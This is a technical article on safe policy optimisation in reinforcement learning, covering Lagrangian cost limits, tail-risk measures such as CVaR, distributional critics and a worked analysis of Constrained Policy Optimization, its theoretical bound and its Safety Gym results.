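# Safe policy optimisation during learning, from expected cost to the distribution of cost

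## Cost limits, safe learning and return distributions

Safe policy optimisation is a branch of reinforcement learning, which trains software agents by trial and error. The agent aims for a high score, as usual, but must also keep some measure of harm or expense under a fixed limit while it is still learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product. If the arm were free to try anything, it could damage itself or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby, long before it became good at the job.

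Most methods limit the average cost of an episode. The average can be low even when rare episodes have very high costs, so later methods limit some other property of the cost distribution, usually its worst tail. Both kinds of method build on the same few ideas.

### Policies, returns and the cost limit

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent is in a state s (for a robot, its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action in every state. In current methods the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. An episode is one complete run of the task.

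The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent follows the policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in s.

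A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c to each step. In Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The cost return C is the total cost, usually discounted, that one episode accumulates. It is a random quantity, because the policy and the environment both involve chance. With J_C(π) for its expected value and d for the cost limit, the standard problem is

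maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Costs have value functions and advantages of their own. A_C(s, a) measures how much costlier an action is than the policy's average.

A limit on discounted cost hardly constrains the end of a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, limited the undiscounted cost instead, which they could do because Safety Gym episodes stop after 1,000 steps. A limit of 25 may therefore be a quite different constraint in two papers, depending on whether they discount cost.

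A simpler approach is to drop the constraint and subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. The robot collected the reward but incurred massive costs when the multiple was 1, and it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward when the multiple was 5. The right multiple lay somewhere in that narrow range, and nobody could have worked it out from the task in advance.

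### Policy gradients, trust regions and clipping

Policy gradient methods improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises J(π) fastest. The usual estimate of that direction, averaged over a batch of recorded steps, is

ĝ = average of ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Âₜ

where Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage. The step makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A second network, the critic, learns V, and the advantage estimate adds up the critic's one-step errors, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), with smaller weights on later ones.

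The data come from the old policy π, which limits how far one step can go. The exact gain from a new policy π′ is the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along episodes of the new policy, which the agent has not yet run. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses a surrogate that keeps the states the old policy visited and reweights only its actions, by the ratio ρ = π′(a|s)/π(a|s). The surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope at π′ = π, but the gap between them grows as π′ moves away from π.

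The usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single state is

KL(π, π′) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) )

It is zero when the two policies choose alike. If a policy with two actions moves from 50/50 to 60/40, the divergence is about 0.02. Schulman and colleagues proved that

J(π′) ≥ surrogate(π′) − [4γM/(1−γ)²] · (largest KL in any state)

where M is the largest absolute advantage. A policy that raises the right-hand side above its starting value is therefore certain to improve the return. The trouble is the size of the penalty. At γ = 0.99 the bracket equals 39,600 times M, and steps that respect it are very small. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate inside a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old one is at most δ. It solves this problem approximately, with a linear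 model of the surrogate and a quadratic model of the divergence. The average over states replaces the maximum for practical reasons, so the algorithm does not inherit the theorem, although in the experiments it tended to improve steadily all the same.

TRPO's constrained step is laborious, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, offered a cheaper substitute known as PPO. Each recorded step contributes

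min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − w, 1 + w) Â )

to the objective, where the clip function cuts ρ off at the ends of the interval and w is typically 0.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1. Making it 20% more likely lifts its term from 1 to 1.2, and any further increase earns nothing. If the ratio has instead dropped to 0.5, the minimum picks the unclipped value, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

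Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best variant with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither safeguard, the average was −0.39, because overly large updates left the policy far worse than random on one task. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside the clipping interval, but it doesn't bound the ratio or the KL divergence. A cost estimate that is reliable only near the old policy can therefore fail after a PPO update. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating clipping as a hard trust region or a safety guarantee.

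### The Lagrangian method and why it overshoots

The most common way to add a cost limit to any of these algorithms is the Lagrangian method. It folds the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the multiplier:

maximise J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

After each policy update, the multiplier moves too:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α( J_C(π) − d ) )

with α as its learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation, which goes up while costs exceed the budget and can come down once they are safely below it. In practice the policy update replaces the advantage A with A − λA_C. PPO with this change is PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline in the field.

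The method can converge to a policy that satisfies the constraint, but it tends to violate the constraint during learning because of how the multiplier is updated. Suppose d = 25, α = 0.01 and the multiplier λ starts at 0. If the policy costs 45 for ten updates, λ rises by 0.2 each time and reaches 2. If the cost then falls to exactly 25, λ stops rising but is at its peak. If a multiplier of 1 would have been enough to hold the cost at 25, the excess keeps pushing the cost down and sacrifices reward unnecessarily. The multiplier falls only while the cost is below the limit, so it is at its lowest when the cost climbs back to 25, and the cost then rises past the limit.

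Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it works as an integral controller, and such a controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it should steer. In continuous time, with x for the policy parameters, f for an objective to minimise and g for cost minus limit, the two updates combine into

x″ + Hx′ + αg∇g = 0, with H = ∇²f + λ∇²g

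This is the equation of an oscillator whose only damping comes from H, the curvature of the objective and the constraint. There is no guarantee that this damping is sufficient. In the paper's experiments, costs oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments.

A larger α shortens the swings, but in their experiments a very fast multiplier jumped between extremes and the final returns fell. Convergence proofs, however, require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies will exceed the limit before the multiplier is large enough to constrain them. Stooke and colleagues therefore added a term proportional to the current violation, to damp the swings further, and a term that responds to the latest rise in cost before the limit is reached. Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) Lagrangian method damped most of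 the oscillation with little loss of return.

A second cause, unrelated to control gains, is a sudden change in what the robot can do. In the circle task of Achiam and colleagues, the Lagrangian baseline kept roughly to the cost limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Running made violations far more rewarding, so the existing multiplier was too low and the cost spiked. In simpler environments, a very high starting multiplier of 1,000 did keep the cost down, but it substantially reduced return.

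Recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, recorded how much of training PPO spent in violation on two simulated driving tasks:

| Multiplier rule | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| ADRC (their method) | 42% | 47% |

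Their rule estimates the disturbance that learning causes and cancels it. It also steers towards a target that starts at the current cost and falls gradually to d, so it allows violations early in training by design. The results varied between runs by roughly 11 to 25 percentage points, and the gain from PID in particular is small compared with that spread. Some newer methods learn a separate multiplier for every state, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillation worse.

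### What "the constraint holds during learning" can mean

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) distinguishes safe execution, where the final policy meets the constraint, from safe learning, where every policy used in training also meets it. The Lagrangian method is intended for safe execution. Claims about safe learning are harder to compare because authors define the term differently. The following example, with a cost limit of d = 25, illustrates the differences. Policy A has a cost of exactly 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 200 in the other 10%.

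The weakest and most common meaning is that each policy in the training run keeps its expected cost within the limit, J_C(π) ≤ d. A and B both average 20, so both pass. Cost regret is a useful measure for methods that fall short of this standard. It adds up the amounts by which the policies' expected costs exceeded the limit. With a limit of 25, three updates with expected costs of 20, 45 and 30 give a regret of 0 + 20 + 5 = 25. The update below the limit counts as zero and doesn't offset the others. Stooke and colleagues estimated this sum from the training data to compare how much methods exceeded the limit while learning a good policy.

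An agent can only estimate its expected cost from a finite number of episodes, so a stricter meaning of the limit is that it holds with high probability, given the episodes the agent has actually run. The difference is large when costs are rare. A policy that incurs a cost of 200 in 15% of episodes has a true average of 30, which is over a limit of 25, yet its measured average will be 25 or less in about one in four batches of 100 episodes. A method with this guarantee has to add a margin for error to its estimate and keep the total below the limit. The guarantee also needs a stated failure rate. A 5% chance of failure at each update still allows an average of five bad updates in a run of a hundred.

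Under the strictest reading, every episode must stay under d. Policy A meets this requirement. Policy B breaks it in one episode out of ten, and neither more data nor a more precise estimate of its average cost changes that. Two uses of probability are easy to confuse here. B can satisfy "the average cost is below 25 with 95% confidence", which is a claim about the estimate, but it cannot satisfy "95% of episodes cost less than 25", which is a claim about the episodes themselves.

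*Saute RL* (2022) aims at limits that hold in every episode, and contains a comparison that shows how much an average leaves out. On Car Goal, in which a simulated car drives to a target, the costs during training were as follows:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
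| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian on tail cost | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO, a trust region method with a cost constraint in each update, had a lower mean cost than unconstrained training but a slightly heavier tail. The PID Lagrangian had the lowest mean cost of the methods that limit expected cost, but the worst 99% level in the table. Task scores were all between 2.7 and 3.0, so the methods with light tails gave up little reward on this task. Results from one task don't establish a general pattern, but they show that a lower mean cost does not guarantee a lighter tail.

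### Measuring the tail: variance, VaR and CVaR

A limit on something other than the mean requires another number that summarises the cost distribution. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the oldest candidate. It is 0 for policy A and 3,600 (a standard deviation of 60) for policy B. Variance treats unusually low costs the same as unusually high ones. A policy with a cost of 200 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest also has a variance of 3,600, so a limit on variance makes sense only alongside a limit on the mean.

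Value at risk (VaR) at ε is the cost level that an episode exceeds with probability at most ε. In terms of the quantile function F⁻¹, where F⁻¹(τ) is the smallest cost that at least a fraction τ of episodes do not exceed, it is F⁻¹(1 − ε). Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at ε is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes:

CVaR(ε) = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, for τ from 1 − ε to 1

For the two policies this gives:

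| Summary of the cost return | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 20 |
| VaR at ε = 0.1 | 20 | 0 |
| VaR at ε = 0.05 | 20 | 200 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.5 | 20 | 40 |

VaR at ε = 0.1 ranks B as the safer policy, because exactly one episode in ten exceeds 0 and VaR does not measure by how much. At ε = 0.05, B's VaR is 200. CVaR accounts for the size of the excess. It equals 200 at ε = 0.1, then declines as 20/ε to the mean at ε = 1. Policy B meets a CVaR limit of 25 only if ε is 0.8 or more, at which point the "tail" includes most of the episodes. CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures, which differ in how they weight the quantiles of cost.

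Some papers state the CVaR level as the probability of the tail and others as the probability of everything outside it, so "CVaR at 0.9" in one paper may be the same quantity as "CVaR at 0.1" in another. Here ε is always the probability of the tail.

### Learning the whole distribution

An ordinary critic learns only expected values, and the expected cost is the same for A and B. Distributional reinforcement learning replaces it with a distributional critic, a network that predicts the full distribution of a return. Write Z(s, a) for the random cost that accumulates after the agent takes action a in state s. The distributional Bellman equation, which *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) put at the centre of the field, relates it to the same quantity one step later. For costs it reads

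Z(s, a) ≡ c(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

where ≡ means that both sides have the same distribution, and s′ and a′ are the random next state and action. Suppose a step costs 5, γ is 0.9, and the cost from the next state on is 0 with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1. The cost return is then 5 with probability 0.9 and 185 with probability 0.1. The ordinary Bellman equation would pass on only the mean, 23.

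With a fixed policy, applying the equation repeatedly converges to a unique distribution, the true one. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) restates for costs the known result behind this, that each application multiplies the Wasserstein distance between any two candidate distributions by at most γ (taking the largest distance over states and actions). The Wasserstein distance measures the gap between two distributions' quantile functions, and its simplest version is the average gap. For policies A and B it is 36, although their means are equal. The 2017 paper also found that this stability breaks down when the equation picks the best action at each step. Policy optimisation is less exposed to this problem because its critic evaluates the current policy, but the policy changes after every update, and the critic's estimates then need updating too.

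A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution. Quantile critics, which go back to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), store m of its quantiles, usually at the levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), and give each a probability of 1/m. They learn the values by quantile regression. For a sampled cost z and a current estimate q of the τ-quantile, the loss on the error u = z − q is

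ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)u if u < 0

A sample above the estimate pulls it up with force τ, and a sample below pulls it down with force 1 − τ. The pulls balance when a fraction τ of the samples lies below the estimate, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. For policy B with τ = 0.95 and an estimate between 0 and 200, the average upward pull is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the average downward pull is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the estimate rises until it reaches 200. For the median, every sample pulls with force 0.5, so the estimate settles at 0, the cost of nine episodes in ten.

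The slope of this loss jumps at u = 0, which can hamper neural network training, so most implementations use the quantile Huber loss instead. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) gives the Huber function as ½u² for errors up to a threshold κ and κ(|u| − ½κ) beyond it. Multiplying it by |τ − 1| for negative errors and by τ for the others restores the asymmetry. The smoothing shifts the solution slightly away from the exact quantile.

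A critic does not see finished cost returns for every state, so it builds its training targets from its own predictions one step later. Zhang and Weng use an implicit quantile network, which takes the level τ as an input and can return any quantile on request. For each recorded step, the algorithm draws N levels τᵢ for the current state and N levels τ′ⱼ for the next one. Written for costs, it then forms all N² errors

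uᵢⱼ = c + γẐ(s′, a′; τ′ⱼ) − Ẑ(s, a; τᵢ)

and sums their quantile Huber losses, each taken at level τᵢ and divided by κ, before dividing the total by N. Once the network is trained, VaR at ε is its output at τ = 1 − ε, and CVaR is the average of its outputs over levels between 1 − ε and 1.

What such a critic can represent depends on how many quantiles it stores. With m = 4, the highest level is 0.875 and all four quantiles of policy B are 0, so the costly episodes affect neither the critic's quantiles nor its mean. With m = 10, the highest level is 0.95, and its quantile has the correct value of 200. But more quantiles need more data. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the estimation error grows in proportion to √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of samples for each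 state and action. Ten times as many quantiles therefore need about ten times as much data for the same accuracy. The theorem covers a fixed policy, a finite set of states and actions, and per-step rewards with a smooth distribution. Many safety tasks don't meet the last condition because their costs are 0 or 1, for no contact or contact with a hazard. A neural critic that follows a changing policy is even further from the theorem's conditions.

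Rare costs make the estimate unreliable in any case. A batch of 20 episodes under policy B contains no costly episode about 12% of the time. Training on such a batch lowers the critic's estimate of the 0.95 quantile, so the policy looks safer than before.

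## Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound on violations

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to prevent violations, whereas the Lagrangian method raises its multiplier after one has occurred. Before each update, the agent predicts the expected cost of candidate policies near its current one, then chooses the candidate with the best predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. CPO was the first general method for neural network policies to come with a proof about the cost of every policy used in training, and many later methods are variations on it. The proof bounds the error in the cost prediction.

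### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

Suppose the agent has just collected data with policy π and wants to know the expected cost of a new policy π′. The exact formula behind TRPO's surrogate, known as the performance difference identity, applies to costs as well:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = [1/(1−γ)] · E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s drawn from μ′ and a from π′

Here A_C is the old policy's cost advantage. The distribution μ′ gives the share of time the new policy spends in each state, with step t weighted by γᵗ.

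The identity holds because the value-function terms cancel. A_C(s, a) is the expected value of c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s), where V_C is the old policy's value function for costs. When these terms are multiplied by γᵗ and summed along an episode of the new policy, every V_C term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the episode's cost return minus V_C(s₀), and its average is J_C(π′) − J_C(π).

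The agent cannot evaluate the formula for a policy it has not run. It can correct for the new policy's actions with the ratio ρ, as in TRPO, but it has no samples from μ′, the distribution of states the new policy would visit. Reweighting does not easily fix this, because the chance of reaching a state depends on every action before it. The weight would be the product of the ratios for all those actions, and ratios of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000 over 100 steps.

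CPO therefore uses the same kind of surrogate as TRPO, with the old policy's state distribution, μ:

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + [1/(1−γ)] · E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s drawn from μ and a from π′

The error of this surrogate has an upper bound, which takes three inequalities to derive. Let Ā(s) be the average of A_C(s, a) over the new policy's actions in state s, and let A_max be the largest absolute value of Ā in any state. Switching from μ′ to μ changes the average of Ā by at most A_max times the total difference between the two distributions, so

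J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + [A_max/(1−γ)] · Σₛ |μ′(s) − μ(s)|

The state distributions differ only because the policies choose different actions. The total variation (TV) distance measures that difference in one state as half the sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| over the actions. For a policy that moves from 50/50 to 60/40 it is 0.1. A different choice at one step can put the agent in different states for the rest of the episode, and this is why a second factor of 1/(1−γ) enters. Achiam and colleagues proved that

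Σₛ |μ′(s) − μ(s)| ≤ [2γ/(1−γ)] · (average TV distance over μ)

Finally, Pinsker's inequality states that the TV distance is at most √(KL/2), and the same holds for the averages over states. Together the three inequalities give

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + [√2·γ·A_max/(1−γ)²] · √(average KL)

The same argument with the signs reversed gives a lower bound on the new policy's return. Unlike the theorem behind TRPO, this one uses the average KL divergence, which is what the trust region limits in practice.

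### The ideal update and the practical one

The bound leads directly to an update that never leaves the safe set. The agent maximises the reward surrogate minus a penalty proportional to √KL, subject to

L_C(π′) + β·√(average KL) ≤ d, with β at least √2·γ·A_max/(1−γ)²

Any policy that meets this condition has a true expected cost of at most d. The problem always has a solution if the current policy is safe, because keeping that policy gives a KL divergence of zero. If the initial policy is safe, every later policy is therefore safe too, and the expected return never falls.

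The bound again permits only very small steps. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, β is about 14,000. If the current policy has a cost of 20, the limit is 25 and the surrogate predicts no change in cost, the margin of 5 allows an average KL divergence of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The experiments in the CPO paper allowed 0.01, nearly 80,000 times as much.

CPO therefore drops both penalties and adds a trust region:

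maximise the reward surrogate subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ

The new policy's predicted cost is now within the limit, but its true cost may not be. Substituting δ for the KL divergence in the bound gives the worst case:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·A_max/(1−γ)²

### How much the guarantee permits

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times A_max. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost of an episode is at most 100. With a limit of 25, the bound exceeds this maximum once A_max passes 0.054. An update that gives the agent a 10% chance of spending one extra step in a hazard, from just one state, can raise A_max to about 0.1.

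The bound is even weaker than a much simpler one. According to the performance difference identity, the new policy's cost exceeds the old policy's by at most A_max/(1−γ). This holds for any two policies, without a trust region, so an agent with a safe current policy already has that assurance. The table gives both figures as multiples of A_max:

| γ | δ | Excess permitted by the CPO bound | Excess permitted by the identity alone |
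|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 5,600 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 140 | 100 |

The third row uses the settings from the CPO experiments. At γ = 0.99, the trust region gives a tighter bound than the identity alone only if δ is below about 0.00005. Most of the slack in the bound comes from the inequality for the state distributions. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it limits their total difference to 14, although two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2.

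Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as having "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The theorem supports this only in that, for a given A_max, the possible excess cost shrinks in proportion to √δ, so a small enough trust region makes it arbitrarily small. At the settings people use, the bound rules out almost no violations. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows J_C(π) and the advantages exactly and solves the constrained problem exactly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CPO keeps costs near the limit.

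Even a tight version of the bound would apply only to the expected cost. Later trust region methods replace the expected cost in this update with a measure of the tail of the cost distribution.

### One update in detail

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more, so CPO solves an approximate problem. Let x be the change in the parameters, g_R and g_C the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and v = J_C(π) − d the current violation, which is negative for a safe policy. H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. For small steps, the update becomes

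maximise g_R·x subject to v + g_C·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The solution has the form

x = (1/η)·H⁻¹(g_R − λg_C)

where η is the multiplier of the trust region and λ that of the cost limit. The agent finds both by solving the dual problem, which has only two unknowns, however large the network is. With q = g_RᵀH⁻¹g_R, r = g_RᵀH⁻¹g_C and s = g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C, the multipliers when both constraints bind are

η = √[ (q − r²/s) / (2δ − v²/s) ] and λ = (r + ηv)/s

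This λ has the same role as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, but CPO computes it from scratch at each update, so it has no learning rate to tune and does not lag behind the cost. Inverting H would take too long, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g_R and H⁻¹g_C with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors.

A policy with two parameters is enough to show what the update does. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so that a step can have a length of at most 1. Let g_R = (3, 4), g_C = (10, 0) and d = 25. The step then depends on the current cost:

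| Current cost | Step | Predicted new cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | (0.6, 0.8) | 19 | +5.0 |
| 22 | (0.3, 0.95) | 25 | +4.7 |
| 30 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 25 | +2.0 |
| 40 | (−1, 0) | 30 | −3.0 |

At a cost of 13, no permitted step can raise the predicted cost above 23, so the limit of 25 has no effect and the agent takes the same step as unconstrained TRPO. At 22, the TRPO step would raise the predicted cost to 28, so CPO changes the step's direction until the predicted cost is exactly 25. At 30, the policy is over the limit, but a permitted step can still bring the predicted cost down to 25, and the agent uses the rest of the step to gain reward.

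At 40 no step in the trust region reaches 25, and the problem has no solution. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ/s)·H⁻¹g_C

The linear and quadratic approximations can be wrong even over a short distance, so CPO ends each update with a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the sampled surrogate and KL divergence meet their limits. The search can correct linearisation errors, but because it uses the same batch of data as the step, it cannot detect that the new policy will visit different states.

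Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. A separate network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. CPO adds this probability to the cost and applies the limit to the sum. This also makes the cost less sparse, because the agent gets a signal before it reaches the unsafe state.

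### The locomotion experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. One was the circle task, with a cost of 1 for each step outside the safe zone. In the other, Gather, the agent earned 10 points for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, all with small policy networks of two hidden layers. The main settings were:

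| Environment | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps per batch | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there in all five environments, following the limit almost exactly in the two point-mass environments. The Lagrangian baseline, which used the same trust region steps and the better of two learning rates, usually ended within the limit but deviated from it during training. CPO controlled cost better without sacrificing return. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limits, so reward and cost did conflict in these tasks.

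Except in Point-Gather, the learning curves show the shaped cost, which includes the safety margin, rather than the true cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO with shaping stayed almost entirely within the limit, while CPO without it stayed close to the limit but exceeded it somewhat more.

The other qualification is that CPO's safety on the harder robots, the ant and the humanoid, depended on a parameter that is not in the theorem. This parameter sets how much weight the cost advantage estimate gives to the critic's later errors. When later errors kept their full weight, CPO took unsafe steps because the estimated cost gradient was much too large. Halving the weight with each later time step solved the problem, and multiplying it by 0.92 instead worked nearly as well. The point mass was not sensitive to this setting.

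### The Safety Gym results

Two years later, CPO failed a larger test on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared five algorithms on its 18 constrained environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo" each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with few or many hazards. The layout changed at random in every episode, so the robots could not memorise a safe route.

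The limit was an undiscounted cost of 25 over episodes of 1,000 steps. Each algorithm trained three times in each environment, for 10 million steps with the point and car and 100 million with Doggo. The table shows averages over all environments at the end of training, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Violation" is the average cost in excess of 25, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

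| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed about 40% of PPO's excess cost, and the Lagrangian methods removed about 98%. On Doggo, CPO's violation was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's (1.065) but well below TRPO's (1.513). Ray and colleagues noted that this contradicted the 2017 results. Their finding carries extra weight because Achiam was an author of both papers.

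The Lagrangian methods kept costs low but achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return overall, and 0 and 5% of it on Doggo. An agent that hardly moves will touch few hazards. Ray and colleagues nevertheless ranked any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, which placed CPO clearly below the Lagrangian methods.

In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that the benchmark exposed the limits of CPO and prompted a change of direction. The next project was the PID Lagrangian method.

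### Why CPO missed the limits

Ray and colleagues attributed the violations to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than those in earlier tests. They did not measure which errors mattered. The set-up and update rule suggest several possible causes.

One difference is that Ray and colleagues ran CPO without cost shaping, which had provided a safety margin in 2017 by compensating for most of the approximation error. Their benchmark therefore tested a less cautious version of the method.

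Noise in the cost estimates is another likely cause. Achiam observed that cost measurements tend to be very noisy even when the policy changes little. Each batch for the point and car robots held 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. In the 2017 experiments, a batch held at least 750 episodes for Point-Circle and more than 3,000 for Point-Gather, the two environments where CPO followed the limit almost exactly.

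In a batch of 30 episodes, the measured average cost of policy B, whose true average is 20, exceeds the limit of 25 about 35% of the time. A policy that costs 200 in 15% of episodes breaks the limit, but its measured average falls within it in about a third of 30-episode batches and a quarter of 100-episode batches. CPO treats the measured cost as exact in each update. A Lagrangian multiplier changes slowly and adds up the evidence from many batches, so some of the noise cancels out. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the humanoid did well in 2017 with 50 episodes per batch, although it used cost shaping.

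The constraint also takes effect late. As long as every step in the trust region has a predicted cost below the limit, CPO maximises reward alone, as in the first row of the two-parameter example. The policy can therefore approach the limit in full-sized steps and may exceed it if the prediction is slightly off. This could explain a temporary overshoot, but CPO's costs were still too high at the end of training.

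One would expect a lasting excess if the estimated cost gradient has a consistent error. Suppose that in the example the true gradient is (10, 6), but the agent estimates it as (10, 0). At a cost of about 30, CPO takes the step (−0.51, 0.86) and predicts a return to 25. The first component lowers the cost by 5.1, but the second raises it by about the same amount. The cost stays at 30, and the next update makes the same error, because CPO does not use past prediction errors to correct its steps. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising for as long as the cost stayed at 30. The same difference appears in control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to the current error can settle at the wrong level, and an integral term removes the remaining error.

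CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward, only when a single update cannot bring the policy back within the limit. It therefore still optimises reward when the policy is moderately over the limit. The trust region also limits the length of the recovery step, so a policy far outside the safe set may need many updates to return. If the cost gradient is inaccurate, the step may not lower the cost.

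All of these methods share another limitation. Ray and colleagues pointed out that an agent learning only from its latest batch of data must keep having unsafe experiences to know what is unsafe. If its policy avoids every hazard for a while, its new data contain no information about hazards.

### Projection back to the safe set

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, addressed the recovery problem. (C-TRPO, a later method, changes the shape of the trust region so that it contains only safe policies.) Their algorithm, PCPO, splits each update in two. It first takes a plain TRPO step and ignores the cost. If the predicted cost of the result is over the limit, it then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within it. In one formula, the update is

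x = κH⁻¹g_R − max( 0, (κr + v)/(g_CᵀM⁻¹g_C) )·M⁻¹g_C, with κ = √(2δ/q)

The matrix M defines what "nearest" means. Setting M = H gives the KL divergence, and setting M to the identity matrix gives the Euclidean distance between parameters. The formula always has a solution, so PCPO needs neither a separate recovery rule nor a line search.

In the two-parameter example with a current cost of 22, the TRPO step is (0.6, 0.8), and PCPO's projection shortens it to (0.3, 0.8). The predicted gain in return is 4.1, compared with 4.7 for CPO, which uses the full trust region. At a current cost of 40, CPO's recovery step lowers the predicted cost to 30 and the predicted return by 3.0. PCPO moves by (−1.5, 0.8), which lowers the predicted cost to 25 and the predicted return by only 1.3.

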